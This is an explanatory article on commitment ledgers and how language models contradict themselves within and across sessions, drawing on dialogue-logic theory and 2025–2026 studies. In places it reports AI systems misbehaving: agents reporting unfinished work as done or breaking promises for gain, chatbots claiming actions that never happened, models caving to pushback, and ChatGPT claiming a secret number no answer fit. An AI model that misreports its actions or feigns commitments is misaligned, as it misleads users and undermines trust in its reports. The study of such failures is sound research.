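# Commitment ledgers and the self-consistency of language models across sessions

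## What a commitment ledger is and what it means for a model to be consistent

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants and software agents, generate claims, conclusions and promises that often contradict their earlier output. A commitment ledger is a lasting record, stored outside the model, of the model's assertions, decisions and promises, and the current status of each. Software checks new statements against the record and gives the record back to the model when it next has to answer. A commitment is any claim or promised action that others can hold a speaker to. The idea predates language models and comes from philosophers who studied the rules of argument.

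Suppose an assistant is helping someone plan a party for 70 guests. In the first session (one conversation, from its first message to its last), the assistant reads a venue's web page and reports that the hall holds 80 people. It concludes that the hall is suitable and promises to book it once the user has fixed the date. Weeks later, the user opens a new session, and the page now lists the capacity as 60. A competent human planner would mention the new figure, take back the conclusion and hold off on the booking. Whether the assistant can do this depends on what it retains from the first session, which by default is nothing.

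### Why a session starts blank

Training sets a model's internal numbers, and conversations don't change them. During a chat the model works only from its context, the text it receives when it produces a reply. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers, describes the interface to the Claude models as stateless, which means the developer's program has to send the whole conversation again with every request. So the model has to read its first reply again to produce its second. A newer feature, still in beta, stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers so that the program sends only what is new. But a stored conversation expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use, so the feature can't carry a party plan from one month to the next.

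Anthropic also tells developers that they can write the earlier assistant turns themselves. For the next reply, the model's past is therefore whatever text the calling program supplies. The model has no trace of a sentence the program leaves out, such as the one about 80 people, and a sentence the program adds serves as a memory even if the model never wrote it. A ledger also reaches the model as text in the context, and the model may use its entries well, badly or not at all.

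Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, point out that developers give a model descriptions of its tools but almost never tell it whether it will run again after the current turn. A chatbot that offers to send a reminder tomorrow, for example, will not run tomorrow unless the user writes to it. They gave several models 293 follow-up requests. In 45.9% of responses, four small open-weight models with no tools and no information about the runtime either promised something that nothing could carry out or reported an action that had not happened. A frontier model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%, but it also judged the replies, including its own.

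The promise about the hall is slightly different. It falls due when the user comes back with a date. The assistant will be running then, but it won't have the promise unless something outside the model has stored it.

### Kinds of consistency

Self-consistency here means agreement among a model's own statements and actions. Machine-learning researchers also use the term for a method that samples several answers and takes a majority vote. Agreement among a model's statements and actions can fail in several places, for different reasons.

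Within one conversation, the assistant might give the hall's capacity as 80 in its second reply and as 100 in its tenth. The first figure was still in the context, so the model failed to use correctly text that it had. If the assistant instead says 80 in a session on Monday and 100 in a separate session on Friday, it does so without access to the earlier answer, because Monday's conversation is not in Friday's context.

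A model can answer rewordings of the same question inconsistently even when it has no conversation history. If a user asks in one fresh session how many people the hall holds, and in another what its maximum occupancy is, the model may give two different figures. Neither conversation contains a contradiction on its own, so a user who asks only once won't notice the inconsistency.

Consistency also covers what follows from a claim. *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* (Mackenzie, 2011) illustrates this with the textbook example. Someone who has agreed that every human is mortal and that Socrates is human may not deny or question that Socrates is mortal, or ask for reasons to believe it, unless they first withdraw one of the premises. Likewise, an assistant that has said the capacity is 80 and the guest list is 70 must withdraw one of those claims before saying that the guests will not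 fit.

A speaker's actions can also conflict with what they have said. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, the philosopher Walton (1993) imagines a man named Smith who lectures his wife on putting family before work. When the day-care centre calls to say that his daughter is ill, Smith argues for staying in his business meeting. His statements need not contradict each other, but his wife infers a commitment from what he does and compares it with what he has said. Tang and colleagues cite work from 2026 on similar conflicts in agents, which accept an instruction about how to proceed and break it in the same turn, report unfinished work as done, fail to act on delayed intentions, or break promises when doing so benefits them. A ledger that records only statements will miss these conflicts unless something also logs actions.

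None of these kinds of consistency amounts to being right. Take two of the assistant's statements:

> The hall holds 80 people.
>
> The hall has room for 70 guests.

If the real limit was 60 from the start, both statements are false but consistent with each other. A check for contradictions would pass them, along with a seating plan and a catering order based on them.

Two statements can also contradict each other without the speaker being at fault. In the later session the assistant ought to say 60, which conflicts with its earlier answer, but this is harmless if it withdraws the old figure and gives the reason. *Risk Agoras* (McBurney and Parsons, 2000) makes withdrawal a formal rule in a system for debating whether a chemical causes cancer: a participant who has asserted a claim must retract it before asserting its negation. *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999)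 goes further and treats some retractions as a duty. Krabbe writes that a person who never gives way, even to cogent arguments, "would hardly qualify as a reasonable discussant".

A test of consistency should therefore count incompatible commitments that are in force at the same time, not incompatible sentences in a transcript. A test that marks down every changed answer would penalize the assistant for updating its answer after reading the venue's page. A silent switch to 60 should still be marked down, even though the new figure is correct, because the user still has the old conclusion about 70 guests and hasn't been warned that its basis is gone.

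### From commitment stores to ledgers

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin introduced the forerunner of the commitment ledger in his book *Fallacies* (1970). He wanted to explain why some formally valid arguments, such as circular ones, are still bad. He treated arguing as a rule-governed exchange and gave each participant a commitment-store, which changes turn by turn. Walton (2010), in *A dialogue model of belief*, quotes Hamblin's definition, under which a speaker who has to stay consistent needs a store of earlier statements and may add a new one only if it is consistent with them. Hamblin described the store as a kind of persona of beliefs for the speaker that "need not correspond with his real beliefs".

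That last clause is deliberate, because belief is private and people lie about it or do not know their own, whereas commitment is public and anyone can check it. Designers of software agents later ran into a practical version of this problem. A rule might permit agent A to tell agent B something only if A believes it and can establish that B does not. A programmer often cannot check either condition, but anyone can check what A has put on record. The same reasoning suits language models rather well, since people dispute what a model believes, if it believes anything, but can read the transcript. One drawback is that a liar's commitment store can show nothing wrong, since, as Walton's paper also notes, lying makes no sense as a concept without belief.

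Hamblin dropped truth as a requirement, along with belief. Teaching notes from McMaster University list the three standards he compared for the premises of an argument: they must be true, known to be true, or accepted by the people arguing. He chose acceptance because, in practice, an argument from shared premises works even when a premise is false. A ledger likewise records what has been accepted, whether or not it is true. It can show that the assistant is committed to both 80 and 60, but someone has to check the venue's page or call the venue to find out which is right.

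In one small system that Walton built on Hamblin's pattern, speakers add a statement to their commitment store by making it and remove it by saying "no commitment". If the other party shows that something follows immediately from what is already in the store, that is added too, and the speaker may not withdraw it while the premises remain. McBurney and Parsons store each claim with a degree of support, on a scale from "certain" down to "open". Asserting or accepting a claim adds this pair, retracting the claim removes it, and a change of confidence changes the degree of support. The pair is already close to a ledger entry, and mainly lacks a note of where the claim came from.

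Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the scheme in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), and Krabbe later summarised the parts that concern retraction. They separate assertions from concessions. A speaker who asserts something has to defend it on request. Conceding something lets the other side build on it, but the speaker doesn't have to prove it. The capacity of 80 is an assertion. If the user says "let's assume dinner costs 30 a head" and the assistant agrees, the assistant has made a concession, and it would be unfair to ask it for evidence later. A ledger that records both only as "things the assistant said" loses this distinction.

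They also distinguish light-side commitments, which a speaker takes on openly, from dark-side commitments, which others can only guess at from behaviour or background. Even the person who has a dark-side commitment may be unaware of it. Smith's devotion to his job is a dark-side commitment. Records of a model's statements capture only light-side commitments.

The third development concerns when withdrawal should be allowed and what should follow from it. Hamblin's system lets both parties retract indefinitely, which makes it hard to make progress. Krabbe holds that the rules should vary with the kind of conversation, with stricter rules for an inquiry and looser ones when people deliberate about what to do. He also holds that withdrawing one reason should withdraw any others that worked only in combination with it. AI researchers automated this kind of bookkeeping in programs called truth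 maintenance systems. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) applies the tradition to medical experts who have to agree on a diagnosis.

*A dialogue model of belief* lists three things that designers of software agents mean by "commitment": a persistent intention, a promise to someone else, and an obligation to defend a claim. Walton takes up the third in that paper and leaves promises aside. An assistant that offers to book halls needs a record of both its promises and the claims it is obliged to defend.

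### Why a memory of the user is not enough

Many assistants already remember facts about the user between sessions, such as their name, tastes, allergies and plans. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of the idea that a good enough memory of this kind would make a ledger unnecessary. In its leading example, an assistant proposes to decline all future cold sales pitches. One user agrees, and another changes the subject. When the next pitch arrives, the assistant may decline it only for the first user and should ask the second, because a user's dislike of sales pitches does not authorise the assistant to answer them.

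The test places 160 such scenarios in histories of 18 sessions and gives credit only when an agent acts in the accepted case and also asks in the ignored one. One memory system, LangMem, scored 0.75 on an existing test of changing user preferences but 0.23 on this one, with the same underlying model. Supplying the entire history instead of a memory did not help, as the best of four models scored 0.14. These were lighter models such as GPT-5.4-mini, and stronger ones may do better. But a stronger model might not fix a fault found in the stored records. Of the assistant's ignored proposals that two complete personal agents kept in memory, between 86% and 100% were recorded as confirmed information or as facts about the user.

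Chen and colleagues respond with what they call a grounding ledger, which holds for each arrangement who proposed it, whether the user accepted it, how far it extends and which lines of dialogue support that reading. In the party example, a memory of the user would contain "planning a party for 70". The ledger would look more like this at the end of the first session:

| Entry | Kind | Rests on | Status |
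|---|---|---|---|
| The hall holds 80 people | claim by the assistant | the venue's page | in force |
| The hall suits 70 guests | conclusion by the assistant | the capacity of 80; the user's guest count | in force |
| Book the hall once the date is fixed | promise to the user | the conclusion that the hall suits | open |

The ledger is then used in a cycle. When the assistant makes a commitment, the model or a separate program writes an entry. Before a new statement or action goes out, a check compares it with the entries in force. In the later session, this check compares 60 with 80. If the new figure is accepted, the system withdraws the old claim and rechecks whatever depended on it, first the conclusion and then the promise. At the next reply, the remaining entries go back into the context. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), an experiment on promises in group chats, contains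 a small working version in which the agent has one tool for adding an entry and another for marking it open, released, done or on hold, and sees its own ledger after every message.

If an assistant with such a record behaves more consistently, the model may have improved, the system around it may have improved, or the assistant may only appear more consistent. Chen and colleagues left their models unchanged. With the full history in context, adding the ledger and its checks raised one DeepSeek model's score from 0.06 to 0.56, so that gain came from the system. It is harder to tell how much of it came from the ledger itself. They also tested a control that had the same authorisation rules and access to the original dialogue but no ledger. In that comparison, which used a different memory system, the ledger raised DeepSeek's score from 0.27 to 0.44 but made no significant difference for a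 Qwen model.

A ledger might make a model look consistent when it isn't. An assistant that reads "80" back from its ledger will give the same answer every time, even if the model would give a different number each time without the ledger.

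## How language models contradict themselves within and across conversations

How much a ledger must correct depends on how often a model contradicts itself without one, and why. Most researchers have studied this by asking a question repeatedly in fresh conversations, or again later in one long conversation. Very few have tested the party planner's situation, in which an assistant makes a claim in one session and must stand by it or withdraw it in another.

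### Random variation

A language model usually generates text by drawing each word, or piece of a word, at random from likely candidates. The same question can therefore get different answers in two new conversations. Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, measured this for advice on digital security. They took 270 questions from the logs of real chatbot users and put each one to five models ten times, in independent runs. Three models picked out the relevant sentences in each answer, and a program scored all 45 pairs of answers on whether they supported or contradicted each other. A question counted as consistently answered if its average score was above 0.5.

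| Model | Questions answered consistently | Average quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 97.4% | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 8.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 94.4% | 8.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.2% | 8.47 |
| Qwen 3 | 89.6% | 7.90 |

The most consistent model, Llama 4, also gave the worst answers. If one answer in ten disagrees with the rest, only 9 of the 45 pairs of answers are affected, so a question can pass the threshold even if one user in ten gets contradictory advice.

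Even highly rated answers can contradict each other. Kim and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic to a website, makes a site safe. In one run, the model answered that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and validation of the site's domain. In another, it answered that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 out of 10.

These were repeated runs with no shared history. A new chat with an assistant that has no memory also starts without history, so the figures are a fair guide to what a user would see when asking again in the same words.

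### Text that builds up in the context

Anything earlier in a long conversation can affect a model's next answer. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled the context, and asked again. In one task, two models spent ten rounds debating a moral dilemma or whether to comply with a risky request. GPT-5 then changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. The figure for GPT-5 rose to 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts.

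Reading can change a model's answers even when nobody argues with it. Geng and colleagues also had models read up to 80,000 words by political and historical figures and then answer 51 survey questions on topics such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, generally towards the politics of what it had read. It changed 10.8% when it did its own web research, perhaps because research agents mostly keep short excerpts and summaries.

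A good argument ought to change a model's answer, but in the reading test the general slant of the text seems to have mattered more than any specific evidence in it. When the researchers blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question, the shifts did not consistently shrink. The headline percentages probably overstate the effect a little, because they include answers that would have changed if the question had simply been asked again, and because the researchers chose safety questions on which the two models already disagreed.

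The models' actions also shifted, though not always along with their stated positions. After the debates, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its choice of action in 40.0% of cases and its stated position in 24.9%. In longer conversations, stated positions settled early while actions kept changing.

All of these shifts took place within a single context. Geng and colleagues worry about an assistant whose views drift over many sessions, but they did not test for this. If nothing carries over from one conversation to the next, the shift should disappear when the conversation ends, and a user who talks a model out of a position on Monday would probably find it holding the original position again on Tuesday.

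### Pushback and suggestion

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 17 models would keep a correct medical answer. A model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. Each later turn offered another wrong option and asked the model to stick with its answer or switch. GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam barely fell, from 90.5% when it saw all the options at once to 89.8% when they came one at a time. The average across the 17 models fell from 57.4% to 41.0%.

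The researchers then removed the right answer, so the model should have chosen "none of the above" and kept that answer. GPT-5.2 did so to the end on 69.5% of the exam questions and 49.0% of a set of real cases from medical journals. Guo and colleagues report that the average model dropped 32.4 points on the exam questions. However, the starting figures they use to calculate the drop are identical to their figures for ordinary accuracy, so its size is doubtful.

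A model that has answered "none of the above" should still switch if it is later offered the right option. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 accepted the right option 92.9% of the time and a wrong one 20.1% of the time. GPT-4o accepted them 94.4% and 53.0% of the time, respectively. Qwen 3 32B accepted both at the same rate, 47.2%, so it was no more likely to switch when the new option was right than when it was wrong.

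A model that switches like this openly replaces one claim with an incompatible one, so it is not committed to both. Its mistake is giving up a sound answer for no good reason.

Models can abandon correct answers even when the pushback offers no alternative. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) repeated "You are wrong" after each answer to a maths question, and the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, fell from 41.0% to 29.1% at its lowest point. When they repeated the question without the pushback, accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points, so the pushback caused most of the drop. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models abandoned right answers about 42% of the time under pushback, but moved from a wrong answer to the right one only about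 13% of the time. Part of that gap is expected, because a model that abandons a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

The most recent evidence is from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), which tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It replayed each exchange with and without a line of pushback and measured the difference in how often the model changed its answer. On 240 short moral stories, when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, the difference was 38.1 percentage points for GPT-5-mini, 25.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 13.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When a user mildly questioned the answer without offering another, the difference was less than 5 points for GPT-5-mini and Sonnet 5, but 21.7 for Haiku 4.5. It was zero for Opus 5 in both cases. A model's score on one kind of pushback is therefore a very poor predictor of how it will respond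 to another.

Huang and Zhang also connect pressure with random variation. They had each model answer every story 21 times before any pushback. Pushback had by far the largest effect on stories where those answers were split. On the ten stories that most divided Sonnet 5, an opposing opinion moved it by 91.7 points. It still moved by 17.5 points on stories where all 21 answers had agreed.

On arithmetic, where there is a right answer, models that switch answers at the same rate can behave in opposite ways. Under most kinds of polite pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went back and showed its working in 70% to 91% of replies, and most of those replies ended up correct. When Haiku 4.5 showed no working, it gave way to an opposing opinion 98% of the time. Overall, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

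Some models will also give conflicting accounts of what they are. *STEMMA* (2026) used adversarial conversations to get models to make inconsistent statements about their identity. By the paper's stricter measure, the conversations produced such contradictions 82% of the time with MiniMax-M2.5 and almost never with GPT-5.4-Nano or Grok-4.1-fast.

### The pull of earlier turns

A model's earlier replies also affect its later ones. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations of 20 turns and recorded whether each reply contained a refusal, contained a factual error or gave in to the user. They compared how likely each behaviour was after a turn that had it and after a turn that did not. On one set of risky requests, three open models refused 90% of the time after a refusal and about 33% of the time after any other reply. The effect was much weaker for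 factual errors. On one set of trivia questions, models were wrong 44% of the time after an error and 32% of the time after a correct answer.

The effect that Simhi and colleagues measured may exaggerate the influence of conversation history. They put similar questions next to each other to keep the conversations coherent, and even a model unaffected by earlier turns would tend to refuse similar requests in a row. Shuffling the questions weakened the effect, but this could happen whether the repeated refusals came from the history or from the similarity of neighboring questions.

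Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the influence of a model's earlier replies more directly. They took conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece, replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model generate its last answer again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

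Although the average effect was small, a few replies mattered a lot. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one earlier reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. With about six attempts per conversation, some improvements would have come from luck. But for one model, Qwen3-14B, the researchers also ran replays without any edit, and the edited ones did better. The results are task scores, not counts of contradictions, but they show that a model's earlier replies can make its later answers worse.

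### Long tasks

Language models sometimes contradict themselves without being pressured, and in ways that are easy to detect. *SKG-Eval* (2026), which presents a tool for evaluating dialogues, gives the example of an assistant that claims compound interest grows linearly with time and later in the same conversation claims that it grows exponentially. As a task gets longer, the model has more earlier statements it could contradict.

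Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, tested whether models contradict themselves in interactive stories based on 100 films. One model narrates, and a second plays a character who tries to rush or derail the plot. A third model checks each reply against commitments about how the plot must go and against a list of established facts, which grows as the narrator adds to the story. The run ends at the first confirmed conflict or after 100 turns. In a typical conflict, a character is on a bridge according to the list, but the narrator then describes them standing in a doorway.

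No model met more than 13.4% of the commitments on average. This overstates the models' inconsistency, because a run that stops early leaves most of the plot untold, so many of the unmet commitments could not yet have been met. The commitments are also rules that the benchmark's designers drew from the film, not promises the narrator made. The survival figures are more informative. The best model, GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of the stories. Conflicts with established facts, the kind closest to self-contradiction, occurred in 40% of its runs and 68% of the worst model's.

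The hostile player explains only some of these failures. GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average with a cooperative player, compared with 22 with a hostile one, and broke plot commitments in 9% of runs rather than 26%. But it still contradicted an established fact in 56% of runs, compared with 60% with the hostile player.

### Sessions the assistant cannot see

When a user refers to an earlier session that is not in the context, a model can admit that it has no record or respond as if it remembers. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, looked for such cases in 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had no memory between sessions. They found 450 conversations in which the user seemed to expect an ability the assistant lacked, and only 8 of these concerned earlier sessions.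 In several of the 8, the assistant explained that it could not remember or asked for the missing details. In one of the 8, the user said their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the assistant asked whether they would like to continue "our conversation".

One case in eight is too few to estimate a rate, and the models are old. The question matters more now that many assistants have some memory, because a user who mentions a conversation from last week may well be describing a real one. *OP-Bench* (2026) includes questions that mention invented past conversations, to test whether an assistant with memory will confirm them.

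Few studies directly test whether an assistant stands by its own claims from one session to the next. Existing multi-session benchmarks mostly test other things. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) compares several, including LoCoMo, which has dialogues of up to 35 sessions and questions about facts and events that do not change. Chen and colleagues' test of arrangements that a user had accepted or ignored comes closest, but it covers what the two sides agreed, not whether the assistant's factual claims stay the same. Results for models from late 2026 are also scarce, and those of Huang and Zhang and of Li and colleagues all concern single conversations.

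### Which causes a ledger could address

A ledger would most clearly help when an assistant contradicts itself because it has no memory of an earlier conversation. It would also let the assistant check whether a conversation the user mentions took place.

A ledger should also reduce random variation, provided it retrieves the right entry when a question is reworded. Huang and Zhang offer some indirect evidence. They took answers that a model gave in only a minority of runs and planted them in the conversation as its own earlier replies. When they repeated the question without pushback, the model returned to its usual answer only about half as often as it would have if the planted answer had no influence. Adding a rationale made the model even more likely to keep the planted answer. A ledger entry might have the same effect, although the model would see it as a note rather than as its own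 earlier reply.

The drawback is that the ledger would make the model repeat its first answer, even if that answer was wrong. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found in a medical case study that more self-consistent models were also more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after allowing for their benchmark scores. A user who gets two different answers to the same question may become suspicious, but a ledger could prevent this by repeating the wrong answer.

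Recording only the model's answer is unlikely to be enough to handle pushback, since many models in the experiments above abandoned an earlier answer that was already in the context. Storing the grounds for the answer may help more. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 a full and correct derivation as its earlier answer to arithmetic problems, pushback made it abandon that answer only 4 to 6 points more often, compared with 17 to 32 points when the earlier answer gave just the result and the verdict. But a derivation with one corrupted step also protected the wrong answer it led to, and the benefit was unclear on new problems. A ledger could at least prompt a check for new evidence from the user, though a person or system would then have to judge whether there was any. They would also have to judge whether a change caused by accumulated text was justified, because a ledger can show only that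 the answer changed.

In long tasks, the form of the record matters. Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini as a narrator with HiAgent, a memory system that condenses earlier events into summaries. The share of runs with broken plot commitments fell from 26% to 4%, but the share with contradicted facts barely changed, from 60% to 59%, and the share in which the narrator ignored the player's actions rose from 13% to 38%. Ma and colleagues suspect the summaries lose details of what the player did. A ledger with separate, exact entries might avoid this, but they did not test one.

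Some inconsistencies are hard to catch with a ledger. A model may make a choice without stating it, such as picking a secret word in a guessing game, and the ledger will have no entry for that choice unless something forces the model to write it down. Answers to logically related questions can also conflict even if none repeats or denies another, and a simple lookup would miss the conflict.

A ledger also does not change the model itself. *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that developers can make a model more consistent without one. In its tests of 26 models on everyday decisions in Korean, making the models separate facts, assumptions and feelings before deciding reduced some of the instability, though the paper does not claim that the decisions were better. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and propose training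 models for consistency. They argue that inconsistency persists because developers specify and judge a model's outputs one at a time, which makes many failures hard or impossible to detect.

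## Choices a model makes but does not write down

Suppose the user asks the party planner to haggle over the price of the hall by email, and tells it to settle on a maximum first and keep the figure to itself. The planner replies that it has a figure in mind, but unless it has written the figure down, there may not be one.

Researchers study such cases with guessing games, where the host has to keep to one unstated choice, such as a secret word, throughout a conversation. This is called hidden-state consistency. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of twenty questions doesn't pick one. It makes each answer fit the earlier ones, and every object that fits them all remains possible, which they describe as a superposition. To check this, they suggested that the player give up, let the chatbot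 name its object, and then regenerate that reply. A chatbot that had chosen at the start would name the same object again, but one that makes up the object on request will sometimes name a different one that fits equally well.

### The Hangman argument

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. The theorem concerns a "public-only chat agent", whose replies depend only on the visible conversation, the user's new message and possibly some randomness. The agent has to privately choose a secret from a set. From then on, a rule fixes the correct reply to each message, given the secret and the conversation so far. In Hangman, the secret is a word, and the rule determines whether a guessed letter is in it and where.

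Baldelli and colleagues define two properties that a good host should have:

- Hidden-state consistency: for some fixed secret, every reply is the one the rule requires.
- Public underdetermination: until the game's rules single out the secret, the conversation leaves at least one other secret possible. In other words, the host does not give it away.

No public-only agent can guarantee both, according to the theorem. Suppose the board shows six blanks, so that PLANET and PUZZLE are both possible, and the player asks for an A. The host must say yes if its word is PLANET and no if its word is PUZZLE. But a public-only host has the same text to work from in both cases, so it has the same probability of saying yes, and can't be certain to answer correctly in both. Writing the word into the conversation would let the host answer correctly, but would also reveal the word to the player.

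### A host that always picks the same word

The theorem is false as worded. A host that uses PLANET in every game is public-only, because the word is part of its program and it needs only the visible conversation to reply. All its replies are correct for PLANET, and a player reading the conversation can't rule out PUZZLE any sooner than the rules allow. It therefore has both properties. The proof wrongly assumes that the secret could be either word while the host's behaviour stays the same, but this host's secret could never be PUZZLE.

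The argument works if the secret can vary freely, so that the same opening message leads to PLANET in one game and PUZZLE in another. The host then can't tell from the visible text which game it is in. So the theorem shows only that a free choice can't last from one turn to the next unless something stores it. A model could still keep to a choice that training has built into it, or one it would work out the same way every time.

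*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes "Taboo" models, each trained to internalise one keyword and give hints about it without saying it. Ordinary models also have favourite words. When Baldelli and colleagues asked for the secret word, GPT-OSS 120B strongly favoured "planet" and GPT-OSS 20B favoured "python" just as heavily. A host with a strong enough favourite would be consistent across games, but a returning player would already know the word.

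A second gap depends on what "fixed" means. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, studied Bulls and Cows, in which the player guesses a five-digit number with no repeated digits. The host reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place. They describe a host that has no number. At each turn, it draws a random number from those that fit its earlier answers and scores the guess against that number. At least one number therefore always fits all its answers, and the answers have exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host that picked a random number at the start. In simulations, players needed 5.92 guesses on average against either host.

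So a host can be consistent in everything it shows without being committed to anything, and such a host can cheat. Kocakir and Ugurdag also simulated a host that always gave the score that ruled out the fewest numbers. It never contradicted itself either, but games against it took an average of 8.37 guesses, or 41% longer. Similarly, a party planner with no real price limit could keep turning down offers without its emails ever conflicting.

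### Forking the conversation

A single conversation can't show whether a model has committed to a secret or is just improvising consistent answers, but comparing several copies of the conversation can. Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program play a guessing game against a model for four turns and then copied the conversation. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, it demanded a yes or no on a different candidate that fit the answers so far. One of the five candidates was the revealed secret. The model passed if it said yes to that one and no to the other four, and had not already given the secret away.

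This test used Hangman and a medical exercise in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a student asks about symptoms. It covered two sizes each of the open-weight models GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 episodes per condition.

| What the model had | Hangman, % passed | Diagnosis, % passed |
|---|---|---|
| The visible conversation only | 2–12 | 2–26 |
| One of four existing memory systems | 0–14 | 0–50 |
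| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98 | 16–82 |
| A private note, rewritten after each turn | 76–100 | 18–96 |

The ranges span the worst to the best result across the four models. In a further check with GPT-OSS 120B on Hangman, forking after two, six or eight turns made little difference.

Players may rarely notice a contradiction despite the low scores in the first row. Kocakir and Ugurdag's improvising host never contradicts itself within a conversation, yet it would nearly always fail this test because it draws a new answer in each copy. If exactly five secrets were still possible, it would have a one-in-five chance of saying yes to the revealed secret and a four-in-five chance of saying no to each of the others, so it would pass about 8% of the time. With more secrets left, it would pass less often.

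The private note is a small working memory that the user can't see. In the most successful design, a second call to the model after each reply uses the old note, the conversation, the latest reply and the private reasoning behind it to write a new note, which the model reads at the next turn. The note was typically under 100 tokens (words or pieces of words), about a tenth as many as were needed to keep all the reasoning.

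Baldelli and colleagues also tried letting the model choose when to update the note. This cut Qwen3 32B's score on Hangman from 92% to 12%. If a similar model chooses when to write to a ledger, the ledger is therefore likely to have gaps.

The 18% on the diagnosis task came from the same model. Poor storage was probably not the main cause, since the model scored only 16% with all its earlier reasoning available. On this task it tended strongly to tell the user the illness, which counts as a failure. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that safety training had made it favour openness, but they did not test this. Either way, a private note lets a model store a secret but can't prevent the model from revealing it.

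### What the memory systems stored

The four memory systems, Mem0, A-Mem, LightMem and MemoryOS, are designed to help assistants recall earlier conversations, but on Hangman they were no better than having no memory at all. Baldelli and colleagues published samples of what each one held just before the fork, which show why. One private note listed the secret word, "planet", the five remaining lives and the letters the player had guessed. Mem0's entries recorded that the user wanted to guess "h", had asked for a lowercase English word and had specified six lives. These entries were accurate records of public messages, but the secret word had never appeared in a public message.

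The comparison was slightly uneven because the process that wrote the private note also received the model's reasoning. Mem0 might have done much better with that reasoning, so the result is better evidence about what a memory should contain than about how a particular product organises it. It is also unclear why Mem0 reached 50% on the diagnosis task with GPT-OSS 120B. That model often named sarcoidosis as its illness, and when a model strongly favours one answer, separate copies can agree without any memory of a choice.

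Google's Gemini 3 did not keep its chosen word when Baldelli and colleagues played Hangman with it in November 2025. The interface displayed a summary of the model's reasoning. On the first turn, the summary gave the word as GALAXY, and Gemini showed six blanks. When the player asked for an A, the new summary gave the word as JUNGLE, and Gemini answered that there was no A. Six blanks fit both words, so the public conversation contained no contradiction. ChatGPT and Claude also played without a stored word, and all three models admitted this when the player asked directly.

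Many chat systems discard a model's reasoning after each turn, which would explain how GALAXY was lost. But Kocakir and Ugurdag report that OpenAI now lets developers feed earlier reasoning back to the model and that newer Claude models keep it by default. The Hangman theorem doesn't apply to a system that keeps earlier reasoning, because the host has private text to work from, though the model still has to write its choice in that text.

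### When the missing choice becomes visible

Improvising without contradictions is hard because each answer has to fit every previous guess, and the set of possible answers shrinks quickly. A host with a number only has to compare each guess with that number. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, a host that respected the earlier answers on 95% of turns still contradicted itself in 12% of games. A host that ignored them had contradicted itself by the fifth turn in 79% of games.

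They then played five games against ChatGPT's voice mode on 26 November 2026. ChatGPT claimed to have picked a number in every game, but at some point between the fourth and seventh turns, no number fit all its answers. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number. The player guessed it, and ChatGPT replied that two digits were in the right place. In four games, ChatGPT named a number when the player gave up and asked for it, but each number conflicted with at least four of its answers. In the other game, it said it had forgotten the number.

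Five games in Turkish on one account are too few to estimate a reliable failure rate, but they show that the problem was present in a major product in late 2026. They also show how late it can become apparent, because until the first contradiction ChatGPT's answers narrowed the possibilities about as fast as an honest host's would.

### A probe after every turn

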